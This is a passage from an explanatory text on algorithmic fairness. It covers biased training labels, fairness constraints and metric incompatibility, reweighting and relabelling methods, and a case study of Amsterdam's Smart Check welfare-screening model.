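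Wrongly assuming that a recorded difference is real, or that it isn't, can make a model less accurate or less fair. If the true base rates differ by *d*, a model with equal selection rates can be right at most 1 − *d*/2 of the time, averaged over the two groups. With true rates of 50 and 25 percent, that limit is 87.5 percent. If the recorded difference comes from biased labels, a model can satisfy equalized odds on those labels and still amplify disparity, for instance by copying a recorded gap of 25 points when the true gap is zero.

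A model that avoids amplification can still discriminate in other ways. For example, if half of each group is suitable, a model that is right about everyone in group A and wrong about everyone in group B still selects half of each group.

### Two histories, one dataset

Suppose an employer has records of 100 applicants from group A and 100 from group B. Each record has a test score, high or low, and a label showing whether an assessor judged the applicant suitable. Half of group A and a quarter of group B have the positive label.

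| Test score | A: labelled suitable | B: labelled suitable | B: truly suitable if the labels are right | B: truly suitable if assessors rejected every second suitable applicant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 40 of 50 | 20 of 50 | 20 | 40 |
| Low | 10 of 50 | 5 of 50 | 5 | 10 |
| Total | 50 of 100 | 25 of 100 | 25 | 50 |

The labels may be right, in which case a quarter of group B is suitable. Or half of group B may be suitable, as in group A, and the assessors may have rejected half of the suitable applicants in group B at random. The employer's records would be the same in both cases.

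More training or test records from the same assessors wouldn't help. Adding features wouldn't help either, because random mislabelling halves the share of positive labels among every kind of applicant in group B.

A high score could mean different things in the two groups, for example if more of group B's applicants had coaching for the test. If the labels are right, a high score means only a 40 percent chance of being suitable in group B. In the second history it means an 80 percent chance in both groups, which might seem a reason to favour that history but does not show that it is true.

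The records can rule out some accounts of past bias. If 60 percent of group B's high scorers had the positive label, the assessors could not have rejected half of the group's suitable members at random, because at most 50 percent of the high scorers would then have the label. The assessors could still have rejected a smaller share of suitable members, or rejected mainly those with low scores.

### Evidence from outside the dataset

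To choose between the two histories, the employer needs evidence that the assessors' labels can't supply:

- **A measure with different faults.** Blood tests played this part for diagnoses, and a health survey did for drug arrests.
- **Identical applications.** Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2021), in *Bias Preservation in Machine Learning*, cite an experiment in which American science faculty assessed identical applications for a laboratory manager's job. Both men and women on the faculty rated the applicant as less competent, and offered a lower salary, when the name was a woman's. Such an experiment can prove that assessors are prejudiced, but not how many labels in a particular dataset are wrong.
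- **New labels.** Fresh assessors can judge a random sample without knowing anyone's group, provided that nothing else in the application reveals it.
- **Trials.** The employer could hire some applicants at random and see how they do. Wachter and colleagues point out that banks are unlikely to lend to people who fail their risk checks just to gather data. The results can be biased too, since someone may fail a probation period because colleagues were hostile.
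- **A check on the test.** Researchers can compare how people of similar ability in each group answer particular questions, as they have for the SAT.
- **A list of everyone who applied.** This would show whether records had gone missing, and from which group.

The answer may well lie between the two histories. Yeom and Tschantz allow for this with a number *α*, the fraction of the recorded gap that is real. If such evidence put group B's true rate at 35 percent, the true gap would be 15 points out of a recorded 25, so *α* would be 0.6. Under their test, a model's selection rates could then differ by at most 15 points. They suggest setting *α* through social research and public debate, which is sensible, but most of that work remains to be done. Also, *α* can't exceed 1, so it doesn't cover records that understate a gap.

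### When a constraint can undo the damage

Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, ask what a learning program can recover from bad records if the groups' true base rates are equal. They start from the best classifier, the one that makes the fewest errors the features allow. It may apply a different rule to each group, but it selects the same share *p* of both. Each person's true label differs from the classifier's prediction with probability *η*, independently of everything else, so the true base rate in each group is *p*(1 − *η*) + (1 − *p*)*η*.

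Group A's records are accurate. Group B, which makes up a share *r* of the population, has records with two possible faults:

1. **Discarding.** Each suitable person in B stays in the data with probability *β*₊, and each unsuitable person with probability *β*₋.
2. **Mislabelling.** Each suitable person from B who is still in the data gets a negative label with probability *ν*.

The program looks for the rule with the fewest errors on these biased records, subject to an equal-opportunity constraint. This requires the same true positive rate in both groups, calculated from the biased labels. Blum and Stangl prove that, with unlimited data, the program finds the best classifier if both of these hold:

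(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)(1 − 2*ν*)*β*₊ − *ηβ*₋] > 0

(1 − *r*)(1 − 2*η*) + *r*[(1 − *η*)*β*₋ − *η*(1 − 2*ν*)*β*₊] > 0

The first inequality ensures that the best classifier has fewer recorded errors than rejecting everybody would, and the second ensures that it has fewer than accepting everybody would. Both inequalities hold, however severe the discarding and mislabelling are, if group B is at most a quarter of the population, *η* is below a third and some correctly labelled records survive.

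The employer's data show why this works. Suppose the second history is true, so that *r* = 0.5, *η* = 0.2 and *ν* = 0.5, with nothing discarded. The two expressions come to 0.2 and 0.7, so the theorem applies. The best classifier selects the high scorers in both groups. But without a constraint, the program rejects everyone in group B, because most labels are negative even among B's high scorers. Rejecting everyone in B produces 25 recorded errors there, compared with 35 for selecting the high scorers.

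The equal-opportunity constraint rules this out. The assessors mislabelled suitable people in B at random, so 80 percent of those still labelled suitable have high scores, the same as in A. Selecting high scorers therefore satisfies the constraint even on the biased records. A program that rejected everyone in B would also have to reject everyone in A, where the labels are accurate, and would make many errors there.

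### Why measured accuracy can mislead

| Model | Accuracy on the recorded labels | True accuracy if the labels are right | True accuracy if half of B's suitable applicants are mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|
| No constraint: selects A's high scorers only | 77.5% | 77.5% | 65% |
| Equal opportunity: selects high scorers in both groups | 72.5% | 72.5% | 80% |

If the assessors did mislabel people, the constraint raises true accuracy by 15 percentage points but lowers measured accuracy by 5. The constrained model selects 20 suitable people who were wrongly labelled unsuitable. Measured against the recorded labels, those selections count as mistakes, and the other model's rejections of the same people count as correct. A developer who chose the model with the higher measured accuracy would therefore choose the one with the lower true accuracy.

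If the labels are right, the same developer would have picked the more accurate model. Even then, an employer might reasonably accept some loss of accuracy to avoid rejecting all 25 suitable applicants in group B, as the unconstrained model does.

### The limits of the recovery theorem

Closely related constraints don't always work. On the mislabelled records, selecting high scorers appears to give B a false positive rate of 40 percent (30 of 75), compared with 20 percent in A (10 of 50). Equalized odds would therefore rule out the best classifier, although it can recover that classifier when the only fault is discarded positives. Statistical parity fails when positives are missing, because the best classifier then selects a smaller share of B's remaining records. When the only fault is mislabelling, the best classifier still selects equal shares, because changing labels doesn't change whom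 a rule selects. Blum and Stangl say that statistical parity fails in this case too, but this seems to be a mistake. Reweighting, which makes some training examples count more than others, can repair either fault alone but not always both together.

The theorem also holds only if the faults are random. Suppose the assessors had wrongly rejected all 10 suitable low scorers in B and 15 of the 40 suitable high scorers. Everyone still labelled suitable in B would have a high score. The best classifier would then seem to have a true positive rate of 100 percent in B and 80 percent in A, so the constraint would exclude it. Real prejudice may well follow this pattern, since a small penalty is most likely to change the decision for people near the cut-off.

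The assumption of equal base rates is harder to check. Blum and Stangl point to crimes for which arrest rates differ greatly between groups while offending rates seem similar, but showing that similarity requires evidence from outside the arrest records. If the true base rates differ, the best classifier usually has different true positive rates in the two groups, so requiring those rates to be equal rules it out. With *η* = 0.4, for example, its true positive rate is 60 percent in a group where it selects half the people and 86 percent in one where it selects four-fifths.

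Akpinar, Nagireddy and colleagues (2022), in *A Sandbox Tool to Bias(Stress)-Test Fairness Algorithms*, tested a fairness constraint on synthetic data, where they knew the true labels. They discarded positive examples from a minority that made up a fifth of the population, then trained a simple model with an equalized-odds constraint. When both groups had the same base rate, the constrained model agreed with the best classifier on 84 percent of cases after training on 300 examples, 94 percent after 3,000 and 98 percent after 30,000. Even with 3,000 examples, an unconstrained model did better if a fifth or less of the minority's positives were missing.

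When the base rate was 80 percent for the majority and 50 percent for the minority, agreement on minority cases fell to 42 percent, worse than tossing a coin. The labels were very noisy (*η* was 0.4), so fewer examples would probably be enough with cleaner data. Unequal base rates are a more serious problem, because more data doesn't remove it.

### Equal error rates and equal predictive value

Unequal base rates also create a conflict between two popular standards of fairness. One is equalized odds. The other, predictive parity, requires a positive prediction to be equally trustworthy in each group. In a group with base rate *b*, true positive rate *t* and false positive rate *f*, the model rightly flags a share *tb* of the group and wrongly flags a share *f*(1 − *b*). The predictive value *v*, the proportion of flags that are right, is

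*v* = *tb* / [*tb* + *f*(1 − *b*)],

which rearranges to

*v* / (1 − *v*) = (*t* / *f*) × *b* / (1 − *b*).

If two groups have the same *t* and *f* but different *b*, the right-hand side differs between them, so *v* must differ too. The exceptions are models that never wrongly flag anyone or never correctly flag anyone.

In the invented benefits office described earlier, the groups had equal error rates, but flags were right 67 percent of the time in group A and 89 percent in group B. To raise group A's figure to 89 percent without changing its true positive rate, the office would have to cut group A's false positive rate from 10 percent to 2.5 percent. An innocent person in group B would then be four times as likely to be investigated as one in group A.

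Alexandra Chouldechova published a version of this result in 2017, as did Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan, though Yeom and Tschantz trace the incompatibility back to a 1971 paper on educational tests. Kleinberg and colleagues' version concerns risk scores. Let *y* be the average score of people who turn out positive and *x* the average score of those who turn out negative. If the score is calibrated, its average over the whole group equals the base rate, so *b* = *by* + (1 − *b*)*x*, or

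*x* / (1 − *y*) = *b* / (1 − *b*).

Groups with the same *x* and *y* must therefore have the same base rate, unless the score predicts perfectly (*x* is 0 and *y* is 1).

The result shows only that an imperfect model can't exactly meet all these standards at once when base rates differ. It doesn't show that fairness is impossible, and if the base rates are close, a model may nearly meet all the standards. The same arithmetic applies to a panel of human assessors.

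It also doesn't show that the groups really differ, because the base rates in the formula are usually recorded ones. In the employer's second history, selecting high scorers gives both groups a true positive rate of 80 percent, a false positive rate of 20 percent and a predictive value of 80 percent when measured against actual suitability, so the model meets all the standards. When measured against the recorded labels, the predictive value in group B appears to be 40 percent, and the model seems to select B's unsuitable applicants more often than A's. The conflict between the standards in this case comes entirely from the assessors' mistakes.

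Finally, arithmetic can't show which standard to use. Yeom and Tschantz prefer equalized odds because predictive parity puts no limit on disparity amplification. With the recorded labels, for instance, a model could select 98 people from group A, of whom 49 were suitable, and two from group B, of whom one was. Half of those selected from each group would be suitable, but the selection rates would differ by 96 points. This is a good reason not to rely on predictive parity alone, though someone who has to act on a prediction still has reason to care how often it is right.

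### Preserving inequality or changing it

Wachter and colleagues call a fairness measure "bias preserving" if a model that predicts every recorded label correctly always satisfies it, as is the case for equalized odds, equal opportunity and calibration. They call a measure "bias transforming" if such a model can fail it, as it can fail statistical parity. Wachter and colleagues count 13 of 20 measures in a 2018 review as bias preserving, though two of those 13 qualify only if a model can predict perfectly without using the protected attribute.

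A model that reproduced the employer's labels perfectly would select 50 people from A and 25 from B, and it would satisfy every bias-preserving measure. If the second history is true, it would also reject 25 suitable people.

An employer can check statistical parity as soon as a model has made its selections, but can rarely check equalized odds, because usually nobody finds out which rejected applicants were suitable.

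Wachter and colleagues argue mainly from European Union law, which they say aims at substantive equality. This means improving the position of disadvantaged groups as well as applying the same rules to everyone. If a seemingly neutral practice puts a protected group at a disadvantage, whoever uses it may have to justify it. In their view, choosing a bias-preserving measure where past inequality is well known could help a claimant establish a case of discrimination, and the organisation would then have to justify the disparity. They therefore recommend bias-transforming measures for decisions about people, but accept that the choice matters less when the aim is to find faults in a model.

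Wachter and colleagues' division is useful for spotting hidden assumptions, but the names overstate what the metrics do. Equal opportunity counts as bias preserving, yet in the employer's data it leads the program to select 50 people from each group when the labels favour A by two to one. The definition describes a perfect predictor, and no model can perfectly predict labels that assessors changed at random. Their worry is much stronger when features reveal the prejudice, as surnames did at St George's, because a model can then copy the prejudice precisely and still satisfy equal opportunity.

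Bias-transforming measures can do harm too. Wachter and colleagues acknowledge that forcing a bank to lend to groups at equal rates could leave people with loans they can't repay, if past discrimination has lowered their incomes. More of them might go bankrupt, which would make the inequality worse. Such remedies can also conflict with other laws. Yeom and Tschantz cite *Ricci v. DeStefano*, a 2009 case in which the US Supreme Court ruled that an employer had unlawfully discriminated by throwing out the results of a job-related test because of a racial gap in scores.

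Wachter and colleagues' preferred compromise is conditional parity, which compares selection rates among people who are alike in some chosen respect, such as salary. This lets a decision-maker justify part of a gap, but whoever chooses the condition can use it to hide a lot of inequality. If women earn less because employers underpay them, comparing only people with equal salaries leaves that part of the inequality in place. Wachter and colleagues want organisations to publish their conditions so that others can challenge them.

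The law may not specify which condition is right. *Algorithmic Unfairness through the Lens of EU Non-Discrimination Law* (Weerts, 2023) finds that courts, like computer scientists, often leave the moral assumptions behind their reasoning unstated. In the employer's case, conditioning on the test score would mean selecting the same share of high scorers from each group. That treats a high score as equally good evidence in both groups, which is true in only one of the two histories.

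## Correcting labels and weights

An employer that thinks its assessors caused a gap between two groups can correct the records before training a model on them. *Data preprocessing techniques for classification without discrimination* (Kamiran and Calders, 2011) describes the best-known methods, which adjust the training data until both groups have the same share of positive labels and then train an ordinary model on it.

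Suppose that in the records, 30 of the 50 applicants from group A have the label "suitable", as do 10 of the 50 from group B. The gap between the two groups' rates is 40 percentage points.

Relabelling changes the most doubtful labels. A model trained on the original records ranks everybody by how likely they are to have the positive label. The employer relabels the highest-ranked rejected applicants in B as suitable and the same number of the lowest-ranked accepted applicants in A as unsuitable. The number to change in each group is

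gap × (size of A × size of B) / total = 0.4 × (50 × 50) / 100 = 10,

which leaves 20 positives in each. Kamiran and Calders choose people near the model's dividing line because changing their labels costs the least accuracy. They also think prejudice is most likely to have decided the outcome for borderline cases.

Reweighting leaves every label alone but makes some records count for more than others. Each record gets the weight

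P(group) × P(label) / P(group and label).

The numerator is the share of records that would have this combination of group and label if the two were unrelated, and the denominator is the share that actually has it. Half of the applicants are in A and 40 percent of all applicants have the positive label, so applicants in A with a positive label would make up 20 percent of the records if group made no difference. They actually make up 30 percent, so each gets a weight of 20/30, or about 0.67.

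| | A, positive | A, negative | B, positive | B, negative |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Records | 30 | 20 | 10 | 40 |
| Weight | 0.67 | 1.5 | 2 | 0.75 |
| Weighted total | 20 | 30 | 20 | 30 |

During training, a mistake about one of B's positives now costs as much as a mistake about three of A's.

For learning programs that can't use weights, Kamiran and Calders suggest resampling: copying some records and dropping others until the counts match the bottom row of the table. The employer can choose the records at random or use what Kamiran and Calders call preferential sampling, which starts with the borderline ones.

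### What the correction assumes

All three methods aim to make label and group statistically independent, so that knowing someone's group doesn't help predict their label. Sometimes it is reasonable to assume that the two really are independent. Kamiran and Calders imagine a survey in which different interviewers visit hospitals in different regions and judge whether each patient is anxious. If one interviewer is quick to see anxiety, patients in that region will look unusually anxious. Making label and region independent corrects for this if patients really are about equally anxious everywhere.

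In their main experiment, they used 48,842 American census records to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The share who did was 19 percentage points higher among men than among women. The women really did earn less, so the assumption that income is independent of sex can't be a guess about the facts. The balanced records represent a country where income doesn't depend on sex, which makes them normative. A textbook chapter, *Pre-processing Algorithms*, accordingly presents relabelling as an attempt to mitigate historical bias.

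The correction worked fairly well by its own standard. A decision tree trained on the original records predicted high incomes for men more often than for women, by 16.5 percentage points, and its predictions were correct for 86.1 percent of people. After preferential sampling, the gap fell to 3.3 points and accuracy to 84.3 percent. The loss of accuracy is small, although predicting a low income for everybody would have been correct about 76 percent of the time.

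Kamiran and Calders also keep the total number of positive labels fixed, because many decisions allocate a limited number of loans or places. This makes relabelling a poor way to repair mistakes that affected only one group. In the previous section's example, the employer's assessors labelled 50 of 100 applicants suitable in group A and 25 of 100 in group B. If they had wrongly rejected half of the suitable applicants in B, 25 labels would be wrong. The formula would change 13 labels in each group. About two-thirds of the 13 people promoted in B would deserve it, but all 13 demoted in A would be suitable. The two groups would end up with almost equal numbers of positive labels, but the number of wrong labels would rise from 25 to about 34.

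Reweighting does better with the same records. The weights make the 20 positives among B's high scorers count as 30 and the 30 negatives count as 25, so the model accepts B's high scorers along with A's. The equal-opportunity constraint in the previous section had the same result, and the effect on accuracy is also the same, a gain if the assessors were prejudiced and a loss if their labels were right.

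Another method, which Kamiran and Calders discuss as related work, compares each person with the most similar people in both groups to find direct evidence of unequal treatment. If the groups fared differently, it changes the person's label. It continues until all the labels are consistent, even if that takes more changes than closing the overall gap between the groups would. This is closer to how one might prove discrimination in an individual case, but it depends on the features fairly measuring how similar people are.

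### Two cut-offs in one model

Reweighting sounds milder than relabelling because the records stay as they were. Its effect on decisions can still be large. Ionescu, Hernandez and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Reweighting is not Harmless*, using logistic regression, a standard model that estimates the probability of a positive label. If the model includes group membership, reweighting multiplies the odds it gives each member of a group by

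(odds of a positive label overall) / (odds of a positive label in the group).

In the example with 50 applicants in each group, the odds are 40 to 60 overall, 30 to 20 in A and 10 to 40 in B, so the multiplier is 0.44 for A and 2.67 for B. If the original model gave an applicant from A a 65 percent chance of being suitable, the corrected chance is 45 percent. For an applicant from B, a 30 percent chance becomes 53 percent. Accepting everyone above 50 percent after this correction has the same effect as keeping the original model and requiring 69 percent from applicants in A and 27 percent from those in B.

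Kamiran and Calders wanted to avoid openly different cut-offs. They thought a final model should not use a person's group, partly because the organisation might be legally accountable for "reverse discrimination". But a reweighted model that includes group membership still applies different cut-offs, though less visibly. If the developer leaves out group membership, the weights can work only through features related to it, and their effect becomes harder to predict.

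### Amsterdam's Smart Check

Amsterdam tried reweighting on Smart Check, a model for screening welfare applications, and disclosed enough for outsiders to follow what happened. The city began designing the model in 2019, the year a national scandal over childcare benefits became public. The Dutch government had wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents of fraud, most of them migrants or the children of migrants, and it resigned over the scandal in 2021.

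In Amsterdam, a caseworker reads each welfare application and sends doubtful ones to investigators, who can demand bank records, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing, according to the Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025). Smart Check was meant to take over this first screening, so that the city would investigate fewer people and find problems with a larger share of them. The city hoped to save €2.4 million a year and to keep up to 125 people out of debt collection.

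Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* gives the most detailed account of the model. The model used 15 features, including an applicant's assets, past benefits and number of registered addresses. The city left out sex, nationality and age, and tried to avoid obvious proxies such as postcode. The model scored each application between 0 and 1 and flagged those above 0.56.

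The label was "investigation-worthy", another of the thick concepts discussed earlier, and the city admitted that staff could interpret it differently. The training data came from about 3,400 past investigations, more than 50 percent of which had the positive label. In practice, caseworkers flagged only around 7 percent of people. The model therefore learned from cases that somebody had already found suspicious, although it was meant to screen everybody.

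### Choosing what to equalise

The city decided to equalise the false positive share, which is the proportion of all people in a group who are wrongly flagged. It reasoned that needless investigations harm the people investigated, so no group should face more than its share. It rejected the false discovery rate because it saw that rate as a measure of the model's efficiency more than of its impact on vulnerable people.

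Lighthouse Reports published these figures for the original model. The base rates in the last row follow from the others.

| Measure | Dutch | Non-Dutch |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| False positive share | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| False positive rate | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| False discovery rate | 39.6% | 33.3% |
| Base rate | 47% | 60% |

By the city's measure, the false positive share, non-Dutch people were about 30 percent more likely to be wrongly flagged. Among people who did not need investigating, non-Dutch people were 70 percent more likely to be flagged. The second gap is wider because a smaller proportion of the non-Dutch group did not need investigating. Even if the false positive share had been 15 percent in both groups, the false positive rate would have been 28 percent for Dutch people and 37 percent for non-Dutch people, so non-Dutch people who did not need investigating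 would still have been more likely to be flagged.

The advisory council that represented benefit recipients objected to the experiment itself as well as the choice of measure. Its comments led the city to use fewer features and to drop age, but in March 2022 the council still asked the city to stop. It argued that only about 3 percent of applications were fraudulent and that the experiment was a disproportionate intrusion on people's rights.

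### Before and after reweighting

The city first tried the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Staff rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. People with a non-Western nationality were almost twice as likely to be wrongly flagged as people with a Western one, and men were 14 percent more likely than women. The results came in May 2022, the same month that the City of Amsterdam's *The Fairness Handbook* (2022) warned that models could spread harmful patterns on a large scale.

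The city also tested its caseworkers, who had the opposite tendency and were more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch people. This seems odd, since the model had learned from the caseworkers' own cases. The caseworkers may have sent Dutch applicants to investigators on weaker grounds. More of those investigations would then have found nothing, and the model would have learned to rate similar applicants as low risk. The lower Dutch base rate in the table fits this explanation, but the rate could also be lower because investigators judged migrants more harshly or because migrants made more mistakes on their forms.

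To correct the model, the city reweighted the training data by nationality. It gave more weight to people with Western nationalities and less weight to those with non-Western ones among cases labelled investigation-worthy, and did the reverse among the other cases. Kamiran and Calders's formula changes the weights in the same directions when the non-Western group is labelled investigation-worthy more often.

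Afterwards, the two groups had almost the same false positive share. In internal tests, the model was 20 percent more accurate than caseworkers at identifying applications that deserved a closer look. In its *Researchworthiness* entry in the national Algorithm Register, the city claimed that the model treated groups more equally than the existing process did on almost every sensitive characteristic.

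Other gaps remained or grew. The city had not tried to correct the difference between men and women. Full-time parents were already more likely than others to be wrongly flagged, and reweighting widened that difference. The city later said it had not looked at whether applicants had children.

The gap in false discovery rates between Dutch and non-Dutch people also widened. Flags on Dutch people had already been wrong more often, and the new weights made the model flag more of them on weaker evidence. The wider gap wasn't inevitable, because the incompatibility result from the previous section rules out only a model that meets all the standards exactly.

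Reweighting also has a different target from the one the city had chosen. It makes the labels independent of group, which pushes the model towards flagging both groups at the same rate. Equal flagging rates produce equal false positive shares only if the flags are wrong equally often in each group. The shares came out nearly equal for one set of applications, but the method couldn't guarantee the same result for the next set.

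### The pilot

In 2023 the city piloted the reweighted model on nearly 1,600 live applications. Lighthouse Reports dates the pilot from June to August, while the Algorithm Register gives April to July. A staff member still checked each flagged application before anyone opened a full investigation, and another made the final decision about benefits.

The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch people than non-Dutch people, and 22 percent more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also increased the number of investigations, and was hardly better than caseworkers at finding applications that warranted one. Some of the project's staff wanted another 12 months to improve the model. In late November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the project. The city estimated that it had cost about €500,000, plus €35,000 for the consulting firm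 Deloitte.

### Why the bias might have reversed

The model was trained on data about people under investigation, so both the weights and the scores reflected patterns that may not hold among ordinary applicants. But the correction seems to have worked on the applications from 2021 and 2022, which also came from ordinary applicants. The 2023 applicants may have differed from those earlier ones. Some deterioration on new applications would also be normal if the city chose its weights partly because they gave equal results on the earlier ones.

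The cut-off was probably too low. On data where half the cases are positive, a score of 0.56 means odds of 1.27 to 1. If only 7 percent of cases are positive and nothing else changes, the odds fall to 1.27 × 7/93, or about 0.1 to 1, which is a probability of 9 percent. By the earlier cut-off formula, 9 percent makes sense only if missing a case is about ten times as bad as a needless investigation, but the city had said it wanted to prevent needless investigations. The estimate is rough because 7 percent is the share of cases caseworkers flagged, not the share that deserved it. Lighthouse Reports says raising the cut-off would easily have fixed the excess of flags, but finds the change of direction harder to explain. Changing the cut-off can also change the gap between groups, but nobody can tell in which direction without the individual scores.

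Chance is a more plausible explanation for the pilot's results than the word "reversed" suggests. The reweighted model had seemed about equally likely to make mistakes about Dutch and non-Dutch people, so the pilot's result for nationality was a change from roughly no gap, not from a large gap in the opposite direction. The numbers were also small. Suppose half of the 1,600 applicants were women, and the model wrongly flagged 98 women and 80 men. The figure for women is 22 percent higher, but an unbiased model would produce a gap at least that large about 15 percent of the time. Ferrara argues that auditors should replace fixed limits on such gaps with statistical tests that adapt to the size of the group, because fixed limits can also miss real differences in large groups.

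Staff may also have labelled applications differently in the pilot than in the earlier test. A flag counted as wrong if a member of staff disagreed with it, and the city acknowledged that staff applied the label subjectively. In the earlier test their answers had no consequences for applicants, but in the pilot they could lead to an investigation, which might have made some reviewers more cautious. The pilot also showed the same pattern as the caseworkers' own flags, with more mistakes about women and Dutch people. If reviewers were quicker to clear women and Dutch people, that pattern would appear in both sets of results, whoever had flagged the applications. To test this, the city could have asked two reviewers to judge the same applications without seeing names or nationalities.

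Small numbers and unstable labels together seem the most likely explanation for the changed direction, and the low cut-off seems the most likely explanation for the extra investigations. The published evidence isn't enough to confirm either explanation. Privacy law prevented Lighthouse Reports from seeing individual records, so the city ran the tests and returned totals for each group. The city couldn't reproduce its original division of the data into training and test sets, and its later figures for the reweighted model differed somewhat from those in its own bias report.

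Group totals can also hide discrimination against subgroups. Hans de Zwart, a digital-rights advocate who advised the city informally, warned that a model could treat migrants fairly on average and still discriminate against migrant women. Kamiran and Calders acknowledge the same difficulty, and their basic method handles only one attribute with two values. Reweighting can cover more combinations, but each combination has fewer records.

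After the project ended, the city went back to using caseworkers, who had shown bias in its own test. Loek Berkers, a data scientist who had worked on the model, said that this was also a decision. He has a point, since the caseworkers' bias was a reason to compare them carefully with the model. But the pilot gave little reason to prefer the model, which flagged more people and found problems about as often.

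### Who bears the cost

Amsterdam could not know who deserved investigation. Ionescu and colleagues avoided this problem by simulating their data, so that the labels were accurate. They generated 3,000 datasets of 10,000 people for each of several conditions. They then trained six types of model with and without Kamiran and Calders's weights. The positive label represented something like an illness, so the main harm was a missed case.

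In one condition, a minority made up 20 percent of the population and had a base rate of 13.5 percent, compared with 10 percent for everyone else. Logistic regression missed 30.7 percent of the minority's cases without weights and 36.8 percent with them. The gap between the groups' miss rates narrowed from 10.3 percentage points to 2.1, but about three-quarters of that reduction came from missing more of the minority's cases.

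| Size of the group with the higher base rate | Rise in its share of missed cases | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members | Part of the narrower gap due to this rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% of the population | 6.1 points | 82 | 74% |
| 50% | 3.6 to 5.3 points | 48 to 53 | 42% |
| 80% | 2.0 points | 20 | 15% |

The small group loses most because reweighting moves each group towards the overall base rate, which is always closer to the majority's rate. For the minority in this condition, the weights multiplied the odds of illness by 0.77.

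Overall accuracy changed by less than a tenth of a percentage point with every type of model, so a developer who checked only accuracy and the gap would have seen an improvement with no apparent drawback. When the higher-risk group was a minority, however, decision trees had almost no gap in missed cases before reweighting, and reweighting created a gap of 4.3 points against that group. A correction can therefore reverse a bias even when the labels are perfect and the population stays the same, if the developer is trying to fix a gap that the model doesn't have.

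Reweighting can also help a minority. When the minority had the lower base rate, reweighting cut its share of missed cases by 11.2 points. The same weights could be right or wrong for a real disease, depending on why the base rates differ. Ionescu and colleagues give the example of postpartum depression. If women from ethnic minorities have it more often and doctors record it accurately, reweighting will hide some of their cases. If the records understate their illness because doctors screen them less often, reweighting may restore some of the missing cases.

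The simulation is limited because it used a single cut-off of 50 percent and contained no proxies, meaning that no feature other than group membership itself was connected with group. It shows clearly how the harm arises, but the size of the harm will differ in real data.

### Comparing the alternatives

Tests on real datasets are less favourable to the standard weights than Kamiran and Calders's original results. *Evolved Sample Weights for Bias Mitigation* (Saini, Hernandez and colleagues, 2025) compared three ways of weighting records across 11 datasets, including two on depression after childbirth. The three were equal weights, Kamiran and Calders's formula, and a search for good weights by trial and error. The search began with 20 random sets of weights and trained a model with each. It kept the sets that did best on accuracy and fairness, and combined and altered them over 50 generations.

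Across the datasets, the formula's weights were not significantly better than equal weights. The weights from the search were better, especially for combining accuracy with equal selection rates, where they beat both alternatives on 10 of the 11 datasets. For combining accuracy with similar rates of missed positives, they beat both on only two.

The comparison somewhat favours the search. Saini and colleagues scored each method on the whole range of trade-offs its models achieved on the test data. The search tried 1,000 models with different weights, while the other methods used one set of weights and varied only the random starting point. A method designed to reach a single balance can't produce much of a range. The formula's weights may also have made models fairer but less accurate, and still led to about the same score. The result is good evidence that the formula rarely finds the best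 available balance, but weaker evidence that it has no effect.

They also point out that equal selection rates are easy to achieve in bad ways. For example, a model that rejects everybody has equal selection rates. This may partly explain why searching for weights worked best with that measure.

Developers can also leave the data unchanged and change how the model learns. On the census data, Kamiran and Calders compared their methods with two early examples of this approach. Their methods clearly outperformed a modified version of naive Bayes, a simple probability model, and did about as well as a decision tree designed to avoid discrimination. Correcting the data has the advantage of working with almost any model. In later research that Saini and colleagues cite, weights found by a search did better than GerryFair, a method that builds fairness into training.

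Changing decisions after training should in theory do best, if the law allows it. Kamiran and Calders show that their own methods can't do better than applying a separate cut-off to each group's model scores. Separate cut-offs change only the decisions the model is least sure about. Ionescu and colleagues suggest choosing cut-offs that equalise missed cases when that is the goal, though they did not test this. Separate cut-offs are also open for anybody to see and argue about. But the organisation must know each person's group when it makes the decision, whereas reweighting needs that information only for the training data.

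### Routine cleaning

Organisations often change labels and weights without thinking of it as a fairness measure. One common way to clean data is to train a model on the records and delete any whose label has a low predicted probability. The effect on two groups can depend on whether the model's inputs include group membership.

A cleaning program that ignores group will predict that high scorers in the employer's records are suitable, because 60 of the 100 are labelled suitable. It deletes the records of the rejected high scorers, 10 from A and 30 from B, and of the accepted low scorers, 10 from A and 5 from B.

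A program that uses group as an input will predict that B's high scorers are unsuitable, because most of them have the negative label. It will then delete the 20 accepted ones as errors.

| | A: positive labels | B: positive labels | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original records | 50 of 100 (50%) | 25 of 100 (25%) | 25 points |
| Cleaned without regard to group | 40 of 80 (50%) | 20 of 65 (31%) | 19 points |
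| Cleaned with group taken into account | 40 of 80 (50%) | 0 of 75 (0%) | 50 points |

If the assessors had been rejecting suitable people in B, the program that uses group membership would delete all 25 of B's correct positive labels and keep all 25 incorrect negative ones. The data would look cleaner because similar people within each group would have the same label.

Deleting incomplete records can do similar damage without any model. If the groups are equal in size, and a tenth of A's records and a third of B's are incomplete, deletion removes more than three times as many people from B as from A. It also changes B's base rate if the people removed were accepted more or less often than the rest of B.

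Developers also discard records to balance the labels. In the depression datasets, Saini and colleagues randomly removed training records with the more common label, because a model trained on few positive cases may learn to predict none. This is sensible, but it raises the model's scores for everybody, much as Amsterdam's training data did. Developers who do this need to choose the cut-off again on data with the ordinary base rate and check each group's errors at that cut-off.

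## Removing group membership and its proxies

Data is commonly considered objective if it leaves out protected attributes such as sex and race. Leaving them out ensures that two applicants who differ only in those attributes get the same result. But *CausalPre* (Zheng, Jiang and Tan, 2025) notes that deletion often fails because the remaining features can act as proxies. St George's, for example, had no column for race to delete, but its program penalised foreign surnames.

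Suppose 100 people from each of two groups apply for a job. Most of group A live in the north of the city and most of group B in the south. Past assessors ignored where people lived, but accepted 60 percent of group A and 30 percent of group B.

| District | A: accepted | B: accepted | Accepted overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| North | 48 of 80 | 6 of 20 | 54% |
| South | 12 of 20 | 24 of 80 | 36% |

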